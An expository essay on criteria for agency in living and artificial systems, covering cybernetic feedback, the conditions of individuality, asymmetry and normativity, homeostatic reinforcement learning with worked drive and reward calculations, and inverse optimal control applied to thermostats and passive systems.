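# Intrinsic motivation, optimal control and goal-setting as criteria for agency in living and synthetic systems

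## What is being asked when we ask whether something is an agent?

Agency is a system's capacity to act on its surroundings or itself in pursuit of goals. People are agents, and on most accounts other animals are too. Some biologists and philosophers hold that every living cell is an agent, others reserve the word for creatures that can deliberate, and computer scientists routinely apply it to programs. The dispute is partly about how to use the word, but there is also an underlying question of fact about how the inner workings of a system that acts differ from those of a system to which things merely happen.

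Many definitions of agency refer to something biological, such as metabolism or a nervous system. Others come from control engineering, information theory and machine learning, and don't mention cells. One defines an agent as something that keeps certain internal quantities, such as temperature or stored energy, within the limits it needs to persist, and does so about as well as possible (engineers call this an optimal control problem). Another defines an agent as something that acts on motives not supplied by an outside task, known as intrinsic motivation. A third requires an agent to set goals as well as pursue them. All three can be stated mathematically, so people can build systems that satisfy them and then study those systems closely.

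### Six cases

Six systems make the dispute concrete.

- **A ball in a bowl** rolls to the bottom. If someone pushes it up the side, it rolls back.
- **A thermostat** measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches a heater on or off.
- **A swimming bacterium** such as *Escherichia coli* moves toward food by changing how its flagella, the filaments that propel it, rotate. Biologists call this chemotaxis.
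- **A robot with a battery** drives about and has to get back to a charger before the charge runs out.
- **A self-maintaining pattern in a cellular automaton** lives on a grid of squares, each of which changes by a fixed rule that depends only on its neighbours. The "glider" in John Conway's Game of Life, a cluster of five live squares, recovers its shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal.
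- **An AI agent built on a language model** starts from a written request. The model, a program trained to predict text, produces the next step (a search, say, or an edit to a file), receives the result as further text, and carries on until its output marks the task as finished.

Hardly anyone calls the ball an agent, and the bacterium is about the simplest thing that many people call one. The other four are harder to classify. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023), a survey of the biological debate, reports the philosopher Álvaro Moreno's view that cellular automata show no true agency because their individual elements have no goals. That reason seems insufficient, since the molecules in a bacterium have no goals either.

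Computer science uses the word "agent" much more broadly. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that the field's standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions, but never defends the premise that artificial systems are agents. A thermostat fits that description. Wong also separates two questions. The first is whether a particular behaviour is an action. Kicking a ball is an action, for example, but the jump of a leg when a doctor taps the knee is not. The second is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly studied the first question, because they took healthy adult humans as their subject and nobody doubted that those were agents. For the six cases, the second question needs an answer.

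### Purpose as feedback

The modern attempt to say what an agent is without relying on biology began with work on anti-aircraft fire. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The project failed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Feedback devices such as steam engine governors and household thermostats already existed, but applying the idea of feedback to everything was new.

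Wiener and Bigelow published the founding statement with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sorted behaviour by a series of either-or divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and otherwise passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, and otherwise random. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if it runs on negative feedback, meaning that the remaining distance between the object and its goal controls what the object does next. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands don't move toward any final condition. A torpedo that homes on its target has purpose in its own operation.

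This scheme excludes the ball in the bowl at the first division, because the energy for its return comes from whoever pushed it up the side. It does not exclude thermostats or bacteria. Rosenblueth and colleagues placed single-celled organisms among the simpler feedback systems, a step below a cat, which runs toward where the mouse will be.

Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence that one analysis covers both machines and animals was that the two can fail in the same way. A machine that chases a moving light and corrects too strongly will overshoot, swinging in wider and wider arcs until it misses the light altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, do the same when they lift a glass of water. The hand oscillates more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought organisms and machines differed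 in material and construction, but not in any way that called for separate methods of study. They observed that an engineer who wanted a robot to behave like an animal would build it from metal and vacuum tubes rather than protein.

The 1943 account leaves out where the target comes from. Although the torpedo corrects its own course, a navy decided what it should hit.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel later refined the account of pursuit by dividing goal-directedness into persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to reach the same end from many starting points. Ball notes that researchers can measure both in bacterial chemotaxis. But the ball in the bowl also has both, and so, to a degree, does a planet, whose orbit can recover after a passing comet disturbs it. Persistence and plasticity alone therefore don't exclude the ball, and anyone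 who wants to exclude it needs a further criterion.

### Determining goals and pursuing them

Biologists have long distrusted talk of goals. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) trace this caution to the worry that such talk attributes minds to things that physics and chemistry should explain. They propose testing whether a thing can maintain itself and reproduce after being isolated and moved elsewhere in its normal environment. A free-living cell can, but a human gene cannot, and neither can a heart unless a surgeon reconnects it. Anything that passes is a candidate for goal-directedness in a weak sense, in which physics and chemistry could still in principle explain everything it does.

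Researchers disagree about what kind of agency, if any, organisms have. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that there is no life without agency. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that it is theoretically unsound, and unsupported by current biology, to claim that organisms have an agency that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain. In *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), also by Ball, DiFrisco grants that organisms are goal-directed but says natural selection made them so. The further claim that organisms devise their own goals, he says, is untestable unless they can report their mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that agency in her sense is a physical process that involves no conscious desire and can be tested for.

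In his 2023 survey, Ball distinguishes how a system's goals are determined from how its behaviour pursues them, which clarifies much of this dispute. Most of the attention has gone to pursuit. Feedback fully explains how a thermostat pursues its goal, and the goal itself comes from the householder who turned the dial. Biologists understand much of how a bacterium pursues its goal, but DiFrisco and Sultan are arguing about where that goal comes from.

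Goals are also determined on more than one timescale. In Ball's example of a hare running from a fox, evolution may have given the hare its general tendency to stay alive, but the hare did not have the goal of escaping this fox until it appeared. An AI agent that breaks a request into smaller tasks likewise arrives at goals that nobody typed in, though the request came from outside. Of the three computational ideas, optimal control mainly concerns how goals are pursued, while intrinsic motivation and goal-setting are attempts to address the harder problem of how goals are determined.

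### Three conditions for agency

The best-developed criterion that covers both halves comes from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which argues that a system must meet three conditions to be an agent.

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and some paper make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, that observer would be an agent whose own boundary needed explaining, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes its own membrane.

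*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues tried defining this by energy, much as the cyberneticists had, and gave it up because of gliding birds. (The 1943 paper does in fact list a soaring bird as passive, next to a thrown object.) A bird that rides the wind spends almost nothing and still steers. They also tried statistical measures of influence, and gave those up because of cliffs: except for a split second at the start, a person diving into the sea and a person falling into it undergo nearly the same physics. Their solution was to look for modulation. Write S for the state of the system and E for the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

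dS/dt = F(S, E)  and  dE/dt = G(S, E).

So far everything is symmetrical. An asymmetry arises when S also temporarily changes a parameter p that governs how the two are coupled. The diver's leg muscles do this at the moment of the jump, when they push the diver from solid ground into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit a weakness here, since whoever writes the model often chooses whether to call something a parameter or another variable.

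*Normativity* means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that arises from the system itself. The motion of planets does not meet this condition, because planets cannot fail to obey the laws of motion. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from a well-defined individual who supplies all the energy, but it is not an action because no norm applies to it. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies the kitten's own norm, but it is not the kitten's action because the mother does the work.

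The bacterium meets all three. Its chemistry produces and repairs the membrane that encloses it, and it alters its own swimming. The swimming keeps that chemistry supplied, and goes well or badly depending on how well it does so.

Barandiaran and colleagues did not apply their criteria to a thermostat. It would fail on individuality because its sensor and switch do not produce or repair each other, and an observer has to decide whether the boiler counts as part of it. It comes closest to meeting the asymmetry criterion, because closing the switch changes how the heater and room interact. It would fail on normativity because the householder sets the target of 20 degrees, and the thermostat is no worse off if the room falls to 5 degrees. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly say that a system which only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency, which also excludes a large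 part of machine learning.

By contrast, Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, count an ordinary home thermostat as an agent. They define an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, whatever it is made of and however it came about. In their view, a system has a goal wherever the tools of control theory or behavioural science predict its behaviour well, which is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". They could agree with Barandiaran and colleagues on every fact about the thermostat and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because only Barandiaran and colleagues think it matters whose standard the temperature setting is.

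A third view excludes the thermostat without appealing to self-maintenance. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) require that a system's own activity change the rule by which it transforms its inputs. An ordinary thermostat always follows the same rule. They present this requirement as necessary for agency but do not claim that it is sufficient.

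### Finding out by building

Barandiaran and colleagues took the living cell as their model but did not restrict agency to life. On their view, being alive is enough for agency, though other self-sustaining networks of processes might also qualify, and they suggest looking for these in patterns of brain activity, habits and social institutions. Researchers could explore this possibility experimentally by taking a clear case of an agent, such as a bacterium, replacing one biological feature with something else, and testing whether the result is still an agent.

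Hunger is a convenient feature to start with. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) replaces it, for a navigating machine, with a motivational signal

M = ξ₁(1 − b) + ξ₂τ,

where b is the remaining charge as a fraction of a full battery, τ is the elapsed mission time as a fraction of the maximum, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are weights. As the battery drains, M rises, much as hunger sharpens the longer an animal goes without food. The substitution preserves the regulatory role of hunger. It does not preserve the stakes, since a robot with a flat battery sits intact until somebody charges it and a starved bacterium falls apart, and those who think self-production indispensable will say that this was the part worth keeping.

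The example also shows that the method depends on someone deciding what "still belongs with the agents" means, and that decision can settle the result in advance. A criterion that requires metabolism excludes every robot, while one based only on outward behaviour admits too much. Kagan and colleagues warn that behaviour is a poor guide to what goes on inside, and that it can also mislead in the other direction, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards. Ideally, according to Barandiaran and colleagues, one could apply a definition almost automatically to a mathematical model without being told what its variables stand for, but they concede that their own definition does not yet meet this standard.

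The method assumes that agency is a matter of organisation, which different materials can realise. Kagan and colleagues adopt this assumption openly. They propose that two systems with the same informational properties should get the same description whatever their physical makeup, though it does not follow that the two have the same moral standing. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) contest the assumption in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*. They argue from the history of life, and from organisms' constant need to counteract entropy by synthesising their own components, that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own. Any agency machines appear to have, they argue, reflects that of the people who made them. Ball's survey likewise grants a programmed robot only pseudo-agency, because its designer imposed the goal, but leaves open whether a future design might have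 more than that.

Building synthetic systems cannot settle this disagreement alone. If a system meets the criterion for agency, the biology it lacks is unnecessary by that criterion, but a sceptic can still reject the criterion. Failure is only weak evidence that the missing biology is necessary, because the builder may have copied the organisation badly.

### The mathematical vocabulary

The computational proposals share a small set of terms, mostly from the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version of this set, which the robot with a battery can illustrate.

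A **state**, s, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's position and its charge. An **action**, a, is one of the options available in that state, such as rolling one square north, south, east or west. The action leads to a new state, s′, with probability p(s′ | s, a). The outcome is uncertain because the wheels sometimes slip. A **policy**, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It may be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same state, or it may spread the probability over several actions. When the charge reaches zero, the robot is in a terminal state, and the only "action" left is to stay put.

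**Reward** is a number, r(s, a), that the system tries to accumulate. The word does not imply pleasure. In engineering, a designer usually picks the numbers, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues use a dishwashing robot to show how arbitrary this can be. The robot should earn reward for clean plates per hour, but not for broken ones, and perhaps more for delicate glasses. It should also be quiet and save energy, and somebody has to weigh all these goals against each other. If its owners then move it to a student canteen with no delicate glasses, the extra reward for them no longer serves a purpose.

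**Discounting** settles how much the future counts. A factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each later reward, so that the total value of a course of action is

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

averaged over everything that might happen. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value; with γ = 0.99, for about 90 per cent. A robot that discounts steeply may drive straight past its charger. An optimal policy is one that makes V as large as possible from every state. Optimal control often poses the same problem with the sign reversed, as a cost to keep small.

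The two remaining terms come from information theory. **Entropy** measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

in bits. If the robot picks each of its four directions equally often, the entropy of its actions is 2 bits. If it goes north half the time, east a quarter of the time, and south and west an eighth each, the entropy is 1.75 bits. If it always goes north, the entropy is zero.

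**Mutual information** measures how much one thing reveals about another. Between an action A and the resulting state S′ it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

the uncertainty about where the robot will end up, less the uncertainty that remains once one knows what it did. Suppose the robot chooses evenly among its four directions and its wheels grip. The result has 2 bits of entropy, knowing the action removes all of it, and the mutual information is 2 bits. Now put the robot on ice, so that it slides to one of the four neighbouring squares at random whatever its wheels do. Its position is exactly as varied as before, still 2 bits, but the mutual information is zero, because the robot's choice no longer has any bearing on where it goes.

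## When does keeping the body in balance amount to pursuing a goal?

A robot that has to return to its charger must keep its battery charge from running out. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, called quantities of this kind *essential variables* and based a general account of adaptive behaviour on them. In his account, behaviour is adaptive when it keeps the essential variables, such as body temperature or blood sugar, within the limits the system needs to persist. His homeostat, a machine he built in 1948, had four connected electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. Whenever a needle strayed too far, its unit switched at random to a new setting, and switching continued until the machine reached a combination that held all four needles steady.

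The idea fills a gap in the wartime account of purpose as feedback by making the target depend on what the system needs to survive. But limits only separate survival from breakdown. An animal that is very thirsty and slightly hungry may stay within its limits whether it drinks or eats first, so the limits give it no reason to prefer either. The idea also relies on trying settings at random, which is a poor way to find water.

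### Reward as relief from need

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a departure from bodily balance creates a drive to act, and that animals repeat whatever reduces the drive. His theory didn't make clear how an animal learns the long chain of actions that leads to a meal. Reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system learns which actions bring reward, explains this, but the modeller usually sets the rewards by hand. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) combined the two theories by defining reward as a fall in drive. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) developed the combined theory and compared it with animal data.

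The theory replaces Ashby's limits with set points, the values that a regulator works to restore. If hᵢ is the present level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point, the drive is

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where H is the whole internal state and the exponents n and m are adjustable. With n = m = 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance between where the body is and where it should be. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

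r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁).

Suppose an animal's energy and water both have a set point of 10. Its energy is 6 and its water is 9, so its drive is √(4² + 1²) = 4.12. A meal worth 3 units of energy raises its energy to 9 and cuts the drive to √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, for a reward of 2.71. A second identical meal raises its energy to 12, past the set point, so the drive rises to 2.24 and the reward is −0.82. The rewards differ only because the animal's state has changed.

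| Energy and water before the meal | After a meal of +3 energy | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 9) | (9, 9) | 4.12 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| (9, 9) | (12, 9) | 1.41 | 2.24 | −0.82 |
| (3, 9) | (6, 9) | 7.07 | 4.12 | 2.95 |
| (6, 2) | (9, 2) | 8.94 | 8.06 | 0.88 |

The last two rows show effects that psychologists have measured in animals. A hungrier animal gets more reward from the same meal, and hungry rats do keep pressing a lever for longer as the number of presses needed for each pellet rises. An animal that badly needs water gets much less reward from food. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in this way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

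The formula also produces caution. From (6, 9), a certain 2 units of energy leaves a drive of 2.24, whereas an even chance of 4 units or nothing leaves an average drive of 2.56, although the expected amount of food is the same. All these effects hold below the set points whenever n is larger than m and m is larger than 1. The exponents can be chosen freely, but a reviewer pointed out, in the reports eLife published with Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, that ad hoc parameters weaken any claim that the resulting behaviour is uniquely optimal.

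### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

The central result of the theory is that an agent which collects as much of this reward as it can also keeps its deviations as small as it can, provided it discounts the future. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂, D₃ for the drive after each step. With the discount factor γ, total reward is

R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ has the coefficients −1 and +γ, which add up to −(1 − γ). D₂ has −γ and +γ², which add up to −γ(1 − γ). Collecting terms gives

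R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change its starting drive, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so it can increase R only by reducing the sum in the brackets, which is the discounted total of all later deviations. The rearrangement works for a path that ends at the set point, and for one that never ends if the drive stays bounded.

Suppose a drive of 4 can reach 0 either directly, through 2, or by a detour through 8. Without discounting, the direct route gives a total reward of 2 + 2 = 4 and the detour gives −4 + 8 = 4, because the final drop in drive also reverses the initial rise. When γ = 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero, so the later drives drop out of the formula and the path does not affect the total. With γ = 0.9, the direct route gives 3.8 and the detour 3.2.

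Keramati and Gutkin took this as a reason why animals discount future rewards, since an animal that didn't would be indifferent between a safe route and a dangerous one. A reviewer found the argument bizarre because it treats a rise in body temperature to 45°C as something a later fall can undo, when an animal that reaches 45°C does not recover. The reviewer thought the uncertainty of the future explained discounting better. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

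They also simulated an agent that starts 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and moves up or down one unit at a time. Long runs of steps in the same direction are improbable, and each time the agent turns back, it has learned a little more about the penalty for moving outward. Among 100,000 such agents, none went further than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 steps. This is reassuring only if agents can survive at that distance, since with a lethal limit of 50 units, at least one would have died while learning.

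Other reviewers doubted that the main result was much of a discovery. One, the originator of the free energy principle (a rival account of self-maintenance), called it "a little self-evident" that optimal control can be applied to homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. Another observed that the equivalence follows from how the theory defines drive. They have a point, since the algebra would be the same if D measured a chess player's distance from checkmate. The proof therefore can't show that any particular animal is regulating its body, but it does show that a learning mechanism that registers only changes in drive will, if it learns well, end up defending the set points. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* compared several homeostatic rewards in simulated bodies and found that the difference in drive performed best, so rewarding changes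 may also make learning easier.

### Comparisons with animals

Alcohol makes rats lose body heat. In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham injected rats with alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. The rats' temperature fell clearly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the signal but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simple negative feedback can't explain that rise, because nothing had cooled the rats, so there was no error to correct.

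Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that receive a signal an hour before alcohol arrives and either start a warming response or do nothing. Doing nothing causes a larger temperature deviation and so a larger punishment, and the agents learned to warm themselves in advance. When the simulated alcohol stopped coming, their temperature overshot, as the rats' had. The match with the rats is weaker than the smooth curves suggest, because each agent could only respond fully or not at all, and the curves are averages over 500 agents. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* (2025) criticizes earlier models for lacking both gradual adjustment and a mechanism for unlearning the response. Its continuous model weights bad outcomes more heavily than good ones and adds a unit that suppresses the response in some contexts. It reproduces the gradual development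 of tolerance and how quickly rats regain it after losing it.

Feeding that bypasses the mouth was a serious problem for Hull's theory. Hungry rats soon learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk delivered straight into the stomach, although it meets the same need. McFarland (1969) trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then made that key useless and introduced a yellow one. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecked faster for a while and then stopped, while the second group never took it up. Yet when McFarland divided the water between mouth and stomach in different proportions, only the total amount determined when the animals stopped.

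To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin separate an outcome's actual effect from the animal's estimate of it. The animal estimates the effect from taste and texture, and this estimate determines the reward, while its internal state changes by the amount it actually receives. Simulated agents that drink through the mouth learn to peck the key as they discover what it does, and stop as their thirst goes away. Agents with the stomach tube taste nothing, so they estimate that the key is worth nothing and give up.

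The simulation sets the estimate for untasted water to zero, which comes close to assuming the result for the stomach group. The rise and fall in the other group is better evidence, because the model needs both learning and satiation to produce it. Zero is also probably too low an estimate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the theory, cites a 2022 experiment by Grove and colleagues that separated what mice taste from what their bodies absorb. The mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

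If taste sets the reward, it can also lead an animal to overeat. The editors at eLife asked how a theory of bodily balance could allow for obesity, and Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food. With this bonus, a simulated agent that starts out hungry settles above its set point. When drive is the square of the deviation, an agent with set point h* and bonus T, eating portions of size K, behaves exactly like an agent with no bonus and a set point of h* + T/2K. With portions of 3 and a bonus of 6, for example, a set point of 10 looks like 11. The agent also behaves exactly like one that has no bonus but underestimates its own energy level by T/2K. Somebody who watched only the eating could not tell whether the animal was overshooting its set point, had a higher set point, or was underestimating its energy level.

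*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to dopamine signals in animals with an appetite for salt. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of dopamine neurons in animals responding to signals for food and for water. Artificially stimulating AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, increased the dopamine response to food signals but not to water signals. This fits the idea that a specific need sets the value of a specific outcome. The formula also implies that hunger should lower the value of water, not merely fail to raise it.

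Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, looked for the deficit in the brain. They recorded AgRP neurons in fasted mice, with four to six animals per test. Activity began to fall when a mouse set off toward food, and fell at contact with it, before the mouse could have absorbed anything. It rose again when the experimenters put the food out of reach. The neurons therefore tracked a predicted deficit, which is the present shortage corrected for what the mouse could expect to gain or lose. A second group of neurons, in the lateral hypothalamus, behaved more like a running total of need that builds up while food is accessible. In simulations, need alone was too slow to get an animal to its food, and the accumulated signal did better. The brain seems to use something like drive, but this drive already includes a forecast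 and needs at least one further quantity to produce action.

### A body that doesn't stay where it is put

In the 2011 and 2014 equations, the internal state changes only by what an outcome adds to it. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that an agent that reaches its set point can therefore stop acting and stay in perfect balance for ever. A living body cannot, because it uses energy even at rest. If the animal in the example lost 1 unit of energy at every step, four steps of rest, starting from the set point, would leave it with a drive of 4.

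Their repair lets the internal state drift by itself in continuous time. The change in the state at each moment depends on the state, on the agent's action and on the time, and the general version adds random disturbances. Reward becomes the rate at which drive is falling. The central result survives, in the form

V = d + ln(γ) J,

where V is the total discounted reward to come, d is the present drive and J is the discounted total of future drive. Since γ is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the policy with the largest V is again the one with the smallest J. For γ = 0.9 the multiplier is −0.105, close to the −0.1 of the step-by-step version.

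Laurencon and colleagues then built a simulated agent that has to keep eating and resting. It moves around a closed area with resources at fixed places and starts with no information about how its body reacts. Walking and running build up muscle fatigue, which prevents running above one threshold and walking above a higher one. A separate kind of fatigue builds up without sleep until the agent can only sleep. After training, the agent's estimate of its future deviation was lower near whichever resource it lacked, so it had learned which places were good for it in each condition. Laurencon and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not compare the agent's survival with that of other designs.

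When a body runs down on its own, balance becomes a goal to maintain, and doing nothing is an action with a penalty. The original theory instead treated balance as an episode with an end, as Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) observe in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. The simulated eater in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, for example, has stores that decay naturally. It eats past its set point, stops after repeated punishment for the excess, runs down, and starts eating again.

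### Regulation ahead of need

The rats that warmed themselves before the alcohol arrived were showing *allostasis*, regulation that prepares for a need before it develops. Insulin released before a meal is another example. *Ch. 16 Homeostasis* (2025), a textbook chapter, also counts fever and the response to stress as allostasis. Before an exam, for example, heart rate and temperature go up while hunger and thirst go down. This response helps for an hour or two but damages the heart and blood vessels if it lasts for years.

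Researchers explain cases such as fever in two ways, which differ on whether the body has changed its goal. One explanation is that the set point moves, so the body defends a higher temperature during a fever. The other is that the set point, and therefore the goal, stays the same and the body relies on prediction. Yoshida and colleagues describe how a fixed set point could still produce a fever. Infection disturbs an immune variable, and a higher temperature helps to restore it, so an agent that minimises its total deviation over time will let its temperature rise above the set point for a while.

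Keramati and Gutkin proposed an experiment to distinguish their theory from allostasis as its proponents had described it, with anticipatory responses as reflexes. If prediction works through learned reward, an animal should also be able to learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth after a signal that cold is coming. They also predicted how an animal would respond to feedback if a lever that had been delivering 1 gram of food began to deliver 0.125 grams. An animal that merely keeps itself above a threshold should start pressing at a steady, higher rate. An animal that tries to stay close to a set point should wait its usual interval, find the portion too small, and press in a burst until it has caught up.

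Anticipation also distinguishes an allostatic regulator from the ball in the bowl. According to Keramati and Gutkin, any system that settles into a stable state can be redescribed as having a set point and a drive. They meant this as a defence against physiologists who think that body weight simply settles where opposing influences balance, but it also applies to the ball, with the bottom of the bowl as its set point and height as its drive. An allostatic regulator, like the rats, will move away from its set point now in order to be closer to it later. The ball never does this, because when released from rest it can't climb above its starting height, even if a deeper hollow lies just beyond the rim. An ordinary thermostat doesn't do it either, since it waits for the room to cool.

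This is a real difference in how the systems work, and it gives some meaning to the claim that the rat is pursuing a stable temperature and the ball isn't pursuing the bottom of the bowl. Whether acting optimally is ever enough to show that a system has a goal is a further question. Watching behaviour isn't enough to establish the difference. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) sets out conditions for finding allostasis in an artificial agent. For example, the agent's internal activity should anticipate later events, and interfering with the mechanism responsible should change the agent's behaviour or predictions. A regulator can meet these conditions without maximising reward. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a design in which a signal based on expected threats to the system's viability adjusts the policy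 before anything goes wrong, but isn't a score for the system to increase.

A heating controller that learns when the household gets up and warms the kitchen beforehand also regulates ahead of need, but the need is the household's.

### Who fixes the set points

The homeostatic criterion explains why some outcomes are good for a system without anyone having to assign points to them. Food is good for a hungry animal because it brings the body closer to balance, and the same food is bad once the animal is full. The dishwashing robot has no such reason to prefer clean plates.

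However, this reason is only as good as the set points, which the theory takes as given. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution adjusts both the set points and the exponents in an organism. They acknowledge that bodily stability may be a means to reproduction, which would explain why parents sometimes sacrifice it. In a simulation, the programmer chooses the set points. For example, Yoshida (2025) sets the ideal energy level at 0 in work on homeostatic regulation and meta-reinforcement learning. If the agent's energy strays 1 unit or more from that level, the program treats this as death and resets the agent and its world.

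Set points can also serve someone else's purpose. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2026) proposes giving artificial agents internal states to regulate. AlphaGalileo's press release for the paper, *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, gives the example of a planetary rover that suspends its work when its battery or temperature becomes unsafe. The rover regulates its own condition as well as an animal might, but it does so because it can't otherwise finish its owners' mission. People may fix some set points for themselves. Yoshida and colleagues cite the proposal that someone who decides to save a certain sum creates a financial set point, and then feels the lack of that money much as one feels hunger. If so, drive reduction doesn't explain the decision to aim at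 that sum. Curiosity is even harder to explain by drive reduction, because no known bodily variable returns to balance when an animal learns something new.

It is also unclear what happens to the system if it misses its set points. In the mathematics, death itself carries no extra penalty. Suppose an agent dies while its drive is 5. It receives no more rewards, and rearranging the sum as before shows that its total is exactly what it would have been if the agent had lived forever with a drive of 5. The agent still has reason to avoid death, since it could have reduced its drive by staying alive, but a designer who wants death to count for more than this lost opportunity has to add a penalty.

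According to *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a closer imitation of life requires a *vulnerable* body, in which a poor internal state reduces the agent's ability to improve that state. The simulated walker of 2021 is already slightly vulnerable, because exhaustion stops it from reaching food. An animal that goes without food for long enough grows too weak to look for it, and then the tissues that regulate its body start to break down. But the walker's program, which computes its drive and chooses its actions, runs equally well at any energy level.

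## Does acting optimally show that a system has goals and beliefs?

In homeostatic models, the programmer specifies the set points and the agent learns to stay near them. An observer of an unfamiliar system has to infer from its behaviour what quantity it minimises, which engineers call inverse optimal control. Rudolf Kalman proposed this method in 1964, according to *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018). But many systems without goals also behave optimally, and optimality is evidence of a goal only if such systems tend not to.

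### The cost behind a thermostat

Take a house with a heater. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target, and u the heater's output above or below the steady level that would hold the target. A room that is too warm loses extra heat through the walls, so

dx/dt = −x + u.

Suppose the thermostat adjusts the heater in proportion to the error x, with u = −2x. This policy is exactly optimal if the cost is 8x² + u² summed over time. The first term penalises discomfort and the second penalises large heater adjustments.

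The proof takes a few lines and covers every case with one variable. If a system obeys dx/dt = ax + u and its controller follows u = −kx, then multiplying out the brackets confirms that

(k² − 2ak)x² + u² = (u + kx)² − d(kx²)/dt.

When both sides are added up over time, the last term contributes k times the square of the starting error under any policy that makes the error eventually die away. The squared bracket can't be negative and is zero only when u = −kx, so no other policy can do better. For the house, a = −1 and k = 2, which gives k² − 2ak = 8. Starting 1 degree from the target, the thermostat has a total cost of 2, compared with 2.25 for a weaker response, u = −x, and 2.125 for a stronger one, u = −3x.

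A heavily damped spring obeys dx/dt = −x, and so does a ball near the bottom of a bowl of thick oil. An observer can describe either as a controller that sets its own velocity u, with dx/dt = u and u = −x. This motion exactly minimizes the integral of x² + u² over time, so the ball is an optimal controller in the same sense as the thermostat.

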